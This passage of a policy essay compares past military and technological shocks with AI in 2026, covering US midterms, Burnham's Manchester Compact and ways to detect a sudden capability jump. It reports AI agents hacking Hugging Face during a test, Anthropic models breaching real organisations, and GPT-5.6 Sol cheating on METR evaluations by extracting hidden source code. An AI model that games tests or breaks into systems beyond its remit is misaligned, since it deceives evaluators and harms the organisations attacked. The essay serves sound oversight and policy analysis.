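Americans were aware of the issue. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development. Their understanding is harder to judge, because nobody yet knows how likely extinction is, but they ranked their concerns sensibly. AI had just hacked secure computer systems, and in October 73 per cent saw a high risk of such hacking, while only 33 per cent saw a high risk of extinction. In 1946, most Americans had not worried much about the atomic bomb.

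### The midterm elections

On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. They took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from the Republicans, according to the Associated Press, cited in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026).

Journalists gave AI much of the credit for the 2026 midterm results. Chow (2026) says in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, helped to shape key races. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler add up some of the money that technology donors spent, mostly on Republicans, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Elon Musk spent about $224 million in Texas, the investor Marc Andreessen and his business partner $116 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife $50 million. Much of this $390 million went to losing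 candidates.

This is weak evidence about AI. Miller and his colleagues also describe national political conditions that were strongly unfavourable to the Republicans, who would probably have lost many of these seats anyway. Wiblin, who would have every reason to overstate AI's role, ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the voters' revolt.

Voters in many places also decided directly on data centres, usually to restrict them. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. Opponents in the March Quinnipiac poll mostly worried about electricity prices, water and noise. A town that rejected a data centre for those reasons had recognised a different problem with AI from the one that worried the Security Council.

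The Democrats' majorities in the new Congress are too small to pass most AI bills without Republican votes. According to Wiblin, they will have 56 of 100 senators and at least 250 of 435 representatives. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic party. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so the Democrats would need eleven Republican senators and about forty Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks some AI bill could get 60 votes, but that a strong one could not survive a veto unless another incident shocked people at least as much as the earlier one.

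He also thinks the Hugging Face attack and the resignation of Jacob Coxon did most to persuade members of Congress to act. Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, left in September and warned that AI could kill everyone. If he is right, the summer's events influenced politicians much more than the public, which was already worried. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place, according to Common Dreams. It had not become law by the start of December.

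### Britain and the Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham became British prime minister in July. At the UN on 22 September, he offered Britain as an "honest broker" and promised to make AI the central subject of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He announced a partnership with the United States on critical infrastructure, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026), but did not sign the declaration led by Finland and Norway. In LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*, the former minister Darren Jones says Burnham should have signed. He suggests Burnham did not because AISI has special access to American models and the government wanted to stay close to Washington.

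By 30 November Burnham was much more alarmed. He told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point, at which AI might improve itself with little or no human involvement. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the AISI letter he relied on. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee them. It saw no reliable evidence that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems.

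Burnham called it "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as an issue since he took office. Two days before he spoke, the Department for Work and Pensions had announced that a cyberattack had forced it to take services offline. He said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that the attackers had used AI. He also said Britain's cyber security agency had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* notes that he gave no breakdown of these reports. Organisations that have just read about AI attacks are also more likely to suspect one.

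He proposed four guardrails, which 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* sets out:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

He wants the G20 to adopt them as a "Manchester Compact" at its summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, almost a year after his statement. He admitted that the world could not wait that long, and said AISI would publish draft technical standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. He also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs.

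The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan notes that a new model may take months to develop, while countries need longer to negotiate an agreement. It adds that the compact was still only a British proposal. Any useful version would have to include the United States, and Trump had already rejected global control.

### Awareness, understanding or adaptation

Most of what governments did in 2026 shows awareness or an attempt at understanding.

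| Act | Date | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury and Federal Reserve warn banks about Mythos | April | Understanding of one danger |
| 22 countries declare that AI must stay under human control | 21 September | Understanding |
| Company heads brief the Security Council | 23 September | Awareness |
| United States and China agree on an incident channel | 25 September | Adaptation, on a small scale |
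| White House accord | 29 September | Understanding, with adaptation left to the companies |
| Super Intelligence Force | 4 October | Search for understanding |
| Local votes to restrict data centres | 3 November | Adaptation, mainly to local costs |
| British Cabinet committee on AI | 30 November | Adaptation |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed 30 November | Understanding |

Some of these labels are debatable. The Super Intelligence Force is a new organisation, so on a strict reading it counts as adaptation, but its first job is to find out what the risks are and what the government should do about them, which suggests that the government does not yet understand the technology. The accord might become adaptation if the companies submit to serious outside reviews, though by early December it had no known means of making them do so.

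The acts of adaptation, like the new agencies of 1958, add something without taking much away from any powerful organisation. A channel, a committee or a zoning rule doesn't require a company to stop training a model, or an army or ministry to change its purpose. Changes of that kind were the slowest to come after Hiroshima.

### The case against the alarm

Trump called worries about AI safety a "hoax" and told the UN that the United States would "only encourage" the technology. Within two weeks of that speech, however, he had agreed to the channel with China, signed the accord and set up a group to study the risks.

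Clayton gave a more careful version of the administration's view. He argued that coming second would increase the risks, especially from hostile countries, and that being first would make those risks easier to manage. He accepted that AI is dangerous but disagreed with Burnham about what to do. Britain in the 1850s similarly understood the ironclad and still chose to let France go first. Anyone who measured recognition only by new laws would wrongly conclude that Clayton had not understood the technology.

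Townhall, a conservative website, went further on 5 October, nearly six weeks after the detailed reports on an attack by several hundred agents. It argued that talk of imminent attacks by rogue AI often owes more to science fiction than to the real state of the technology. A better objection is that the incidents showed poor containment and single-minded agents, and are weak evidence about whether AI will soon escape human control altogether. OpenAI had set the attacking agents a hacking test, and METR concluded that they seemed mainly focused on how the test would score them. Anthropic's models also breached real organisations during badly set-up tests. But Burnham and AISI were worried about whether developers can contain and oversee their systems, so the objection reduces the grounds for alarm without removing them.

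Past warnings about AI have also been wrong. In 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked AI-powered misinformation as the world's greatest short-term threat. The Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation, notes that such misinformation had little effect on the 2024 elections and did not disrupt those in 2026 either.

Other critics think the warnings serve the people who give them. David Sacks, who preceded Clayton as Trump's AI czar, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to win regulations that would suit it. The statistician Will Fithian made the opposite complaint about an essay published in late November 2026 by Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI. Wang had warned that superintelligence was arriving and that people might lose control of it. Fithian pointed out that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that governments should make it do so. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein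 said there was no risk of superintelligence and that the danger came from the people who owned the software.

Self-interest is a good reason to check what company heads say, but a company or government that wants to win the AI race also gains by calling the danger a hoax. Self-interest does not explain every warning, either. NDTV reported that Coxon left Anthropic before his shares had vested, so his warning probably cost him money.

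The public seems to have formed its view without trusting the companies. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73 per cent were at least somewhat concerned about human survival. At least 47 per cent must therefore have distrusted those leaders while sharing their concern about survival.

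## What the historical cases imply for sudden jumps in AI

Most Americans were already worried about AI before the incidents of summer 2026 became public. But people can worry about a technology in general and still miss a particular jump in its abilities. The earlier cases give some idea of how long it takes to notice such a jump, if they are compared using the same starting points and stages.

| Case | First working device | First convincing demonstration | Awareness | Understanding | Adaptation |
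|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns, western Europe | 1324–27 | Odruik, 1377 | By the 1350s | 1369 in Burgundy; after 1494 in Italy | 1420s for sieges; 1521 for defences |
| Ironclad, Britain | 1855 | Kinburn, October 1855 | 1855 | By May 1859 | August 1861 |
| Aeroplane, United States | December 1903 | Le Mans, August 1908 | End of 1906 for specialists; August 1908 for the public | December 1907, when the Army invites bids | August 1909 |
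| Chlorine, Britain | April 1915 | Ypres, April 1915 | Same day | Within days | September 1915 |
| Atomic bomb, United States | 16 July 1945 | Hiroshima, 6 August 1945 | Within a day | November 1945, with Brodie's paper | August 1946 for a new agency; late 1960 for a single war plan |
| Guided bombs, China | Long before 1991 | Iraq, January 1991 | Early 1991 | June 1991 | January 1993 for strategy; from 2015 for command |
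| Chatbots, Britain | June 2020 (GPT-3) | November 2022 | December 2022 | Still in dispute | April 2023 for a taskforce |

The familiar contrast between centuries for guns and days for the atomic bomb reflects awareness more than adaptation. Europeans took up to thirty years after the first working gun to become generally aware of guns, while the world became aware of the bomb within three weeks of the first working device, about 500 times faster. If the war plan of 1960 marks the end of adaptation to the bomb, societies adapted to it only six or seven times faster than to guns, measured from the first working device. Measured from the first convincing demonstration, they adapted about three times faster, because some 45 years passed between the demonstration of guns at Odruik and the sieges of the 1420s.

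### What made recognition fast

A single visible event raised awareness more than anything else did. After Ypres, Hiroshima and the release of ChatGPT, people knew within days that something new existed and worked. Electricity had no such event and spread slowly. Visible events did much less to help people understand the new technology. Officers have watched many videos of drone strikes in Ukraine and still disagree about what the strikes mean.

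Recognition also depends on whether outsiders can check the effect for themselves, because a true claim achieved little when people had reason to doubt whoever made it. Much of the press doubted the Wrights until the flights at Le Mans, Allied commanders mostly disbelieved the deserter's warning before Ypres, and the Japanese government waited for its own physicist to inspect Hiroshima.

Insiders have a mixed record of helping societies recognise technological shocks. The Smyth report quickly gave Americans a good deal of information about the bomb, but secrecy had kept the Frisch-Peierls memorandum from strategists who could have used it. The German physicists at Farm Hall understood fission, yet at first refused to believe news of the bomb. Insiders seem to help only if they have not already convinced themselves that the technology is impossible, and if other people can read their work.

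How hard it is to adapt matters mostly after people have understood the shock. Britain copied chlorine much sooner than mustard gas, which was harder to make, and Congress created new agencies far sooner than the armed services agreed on a nuclear war plan.

An active rival has a similar effect. Competition with France made Britain adopt ironclads quickly, while the United States, with no threatening neighbour, was slow to buy aeroplanes. But a rival isn't always necessary or enough. China changed its strategy in 1993, when its leaders felt safer than ever, and France and England were at war for much of the period in which guns remained poor.

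None of these causes explains very well why people sometimes understood a shock quickly. They understood a new weapon soonest when it bore on a question they had already been studying. Naval designers already knew the arguments for heavy guns when *Dreadnought* appeared, and American bank regulators already knew about weak software when they heard of Claude Mythos. If this pattern holds, officials would be slowest to understand a jump in AI that raised a problem they had never considered.

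Seven cases cannot prove any of this. Five causes, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, so at least 25 combinations have no example in the table. The cases are also all famous. A fair sample would include weapons that people hailed as revolutionary but that came to nothing, like the destructive rays that magazines expected from electricity, and shocks that everyone missed, which are hard to list. Hindsight affects the dates too. Brodie's paper marks the moment of understanding only because so many later strategists agreed with him. Anyone who sides with his critics Lieber and Press would choose a different date, and might not count his paper as understanding at all.

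### Nuclear weapons or electricity

Whether these lessons apply to AI depends partly on which historical case it resembles. Sophia Hatz's survey, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, covers 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The usual justification for the comparison is that both technologies grew out of scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, and could do harm on a global scale. The works also list large differences. Inspectors cannot detect AI as they can uranium, because it is software. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled nuclear research from early on. And there is no agreement about the dangers of AI like the one that followed Hiroshima.

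Hatz argues that the comparison can still be useful despite these differences, because most writers do not need the two technologies to be alike. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, look for mistakes to avoid, or use the Baruch Plan to show that serious people once considered very radical ideas. Ord, for example, concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that ideas for powerful AI would leak even from a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos. Rivals would then be close behind, so a developer who left safety research until the end would have little time for it.

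This is a good defence of the analogy as a source of ideas, but it doesn't help with prediction. A forecast that the world would recognise a jump in AI as fast as it recognised the bomb depends on the two being alike, above all in having an event like Hiroshima. The survey also includes only works that discuss a nuclear case to make recommendations about AI, so it leaves out people who think the comparison is a waste of time.

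In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make a more direct case for the comparison. They think likening AI to electricity or the printing press hides the danger to national security, and prefer to compare it with nuclear, chemical and biological technology. They start with Rutherford's "moonshine" remark of 1933 and Szilard's reply, and write that AI is at a similar stage. The anecdote is weak evidence about AI because it concerns one physicist's mistake about a different technology.

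Hendrycks and his colleagues make a better argument about strategy. A state that built superintelligence first could use it to speed up all its later military research, so its rivals could not safely wait to see the results. They expect rivals to sabotage any project that came close to building it, through cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

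Such a deterrent works only if rivals notice a project in time, and in the 1940s they were bad at this. The German physicists thought they were ahead of the Allies, and Beria distrusted the accurate reports his own spies obtained. Hendrycks and his colleagues recommend more openness about data centres, which would help reveal a new project. But a data centre looks much the same from outside whether its models are improving slowly or suddenly.

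Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue the opposite in *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the products that companies build with them, and both from the much slower changes in how organisations work. Their main precedent is the electrification of factories. Owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and working methods, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. They also warn that models are less useful than their test scores imply, because a lawyer's job involves much more than passing the bar exam.

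Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, also compared AI with electricity and the combustion engine. Under his theory of adoption capacity, military AI that resembles commercial products should spread quickly between countries, while AI that needs enormous computing power would favour the richest countries. But he limited the article to systems that do one narrow task, such as AlphaGo, so it does not cover AI that could help build better AI.

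Slow adoption and a sudden jump could easily happen together. A company might make several years of progress in a few months while hospitals and ministries took decades to use the results. Slow adoption would make the jump harder to notice, because anyone who judged AI by its economic effects would see nothing unusual. Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, writes that people who consider AI a normal technology, as he does, prefer market indicators, while those who expect it to transform or destroy the world listen to people who work in the industry. The second group would probably hear of a jump first and have trouble convincing anyone else.

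### A jump inside a laboratory

An AI company can use a new model for its own research without releasing it, so a jump could happen without any public event. The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. They estimated that the test scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

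The public could not have seen this clearly. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* attributes the speed-up to unreleased models and lists three that finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see steady progress with one step up at Claude Mythos.

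The estimate is very uncertain. Bot Mutiny reports that METR got between 1.1 and 2.9 using other reasonable methods, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or the company may tune its models to tests less than its competitors do.

AI Impacts' measure of discontinuities puts the speed-up in proportion. In a year, Anthropic's models made 1.9 years of progress at the old rate, so they ended up 0.9 years ahead of the old trend, and AI Impacts calls a jump substantial only at ten years. But a lead of that size could also build up gradually. Suppose the pace doubled every year, from 1.9 to 3.8 and then 7.6 times the old rate. After three years the lead would be

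0.9 + 2.8 + 6.6 = 10.3 years

The doubling is only an illustration, though METR did see a significant risk of faster acceleration. In this example, each model might be only modestly better than the last, so there would be no obvious day to raise the alarm.

The scientists who tested the atomic bomb in New Mexico in July 1945 could see that it had worked, but Anthropic's researchers had to use surveys, test scores and interviews to infer how much AI was speeding up their work. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company said in a public report in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher.

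Outsiders also can't check METR's result properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. Szilard made much the same argument in 1939, and it may be right, but the redactions leave the public in the position of newspaper readers in 1906, who had to take the Wrights' word that they had flown. A company that wants revenue will probably release better models eventually, so secrecy is more likely to delay recognition than to prevent it.

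### Measuring what models can do

Regular testing is the obvious way to detect a jump that comes without a demonstration. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take people. It can reveal a jump within days or weeks of METR getting access to a model, if the test includes tasks hard enough to show it.

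In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements of time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the usual pace as one doubling every four months. At that pace, going from 16 to 1,024 hours takes six doublings, or two years. A test that stops at 16 hours could give two models the same result even if one was two years ahead of the other.

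METR extended the test in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, the new tasks include much longer ones and some that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of them useful, which leaves plenty of room for a later model to do better. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, introduced another test on which models have plenty of room to improve. It covers fields from chip design to law, and the best model scores 12 per cent.

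However, long tasks are slow to prepare. A person working 40 hours a week needs 25 weeks to finish a 1,000-hour task, which is longer than the four months the time horizon takes to double. METR therefore has to estimate how long some tasks would take, which makes the result less certain at the task lengths where a jump would appear.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Someone reading the graph could mistake fast progress over the easier range for a sudden jump in ability, or underrate progress over the harder range.

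Models can also cheat on tests. In June, METR (2026) reported that its time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating, which included extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. A sudden rise in scores might therefore come from greater capability or from more cheating, and working out which takes time.

### Institutes and evaluators

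Government institutes could detect a dangerous ability before the public encounters it, as Britain's AISI did with Mythos. But they normally test only what developers choose to show them, often shortly before release, when the company may already have been using the model for months. Testing time is also short. METR (2026), which is independent of government, had ten business days of access for five tasks when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and Anthropic could review and edit the published summary.

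Money is another limit. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the main American testing centre at $15 million and that of Britain's AISI at almost $90 million, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. The American budget comes to about $250,000 per model. China has no single specialised institute. In the version of their commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, Lee and Hedlin write that many of China's most technically skilled experts work at private institutes that cannot make companies show them their best models.

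Evaluators who work inside a company can see unreleased models, so they could notice a jump months before an institute that waits for a release. METR published its assessment of Anthropic a week after the work there ended. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also promised six METR staff "employee-like" access. But the company decides how much they see, whereas bank examiners have much firmer guarantees of independence. An arrangement like this could fail when it mattered most, if a company with a large lead decided its results were too sensitive to share.

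### Forecasts

Expert forecasts could help officials prepare for a sudden jump in AI, though they cannot reveal a hidden one. So far they have tended to predict slower progress than has occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

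AI specialists were also surprised in November. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz says that several prominent forecasters brought their dates forward after the METR report, and complains that they should have done so months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying much the same about themselves.

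His complaint is a little unfair, because AI companies have an interest in sounding impressive and an outside check deserves more weight. But it does show that forecasters change their minds when someone publishes evidence they trust, so they are unlikely to notice a jump before whoever collects that evidence. They may also overreact. Mowshowitz himself thinks some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a possibility.

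### Duties to report

Laws can make companies disclose information they would rather keep quiet, but no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Lee and Hedlin note that bills to create such duties have stalled in Congress. The White House accord also sets no deadlines for reporting. This weakens the incident channel between the United States and China, because a government can't share incidents it doesn't know about. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says both countries would first need domestic rules that make companies report serious incidents.

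Some states have gone further, with measures such as Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will give large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one happened. If such a rule had covered the Hugging Face attack, the 72 hours would have started on 20 July, when OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible. The report would have been due on 23 July, a week after Hugging Face announced the break-in. The deadline would not apply to a jump in AI that causes no incident.

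Independent audits could fill that gap if auditors had the right to examine unreleased models. Mother Jones describes requirements for such audits as still slowly taking shape. An annual audit would also be slow compared with the pace of development in 2026, when Anthropic finished training three new models in about four months.

Requiring companies to report how much AI is speeding up their AI research would come closest to detecting a sudden jump inside a laboratory. OpenAI favours such a requirement and has begun to publish its own figures. It estimates in *Research acceleration* that the share of research tasks its agents complete on their own rose between March and October from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. A regulator who received such figures every month could see a sudden change within weeks, even if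 the company released nothing.

People would still disagree about what the figures meant. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than the famous graphs suggest, and that the gap is widening. Companies would also be assessing their own models. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a February risk report from Anthropic and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because of the size and wording of a survey about how staff used the model.
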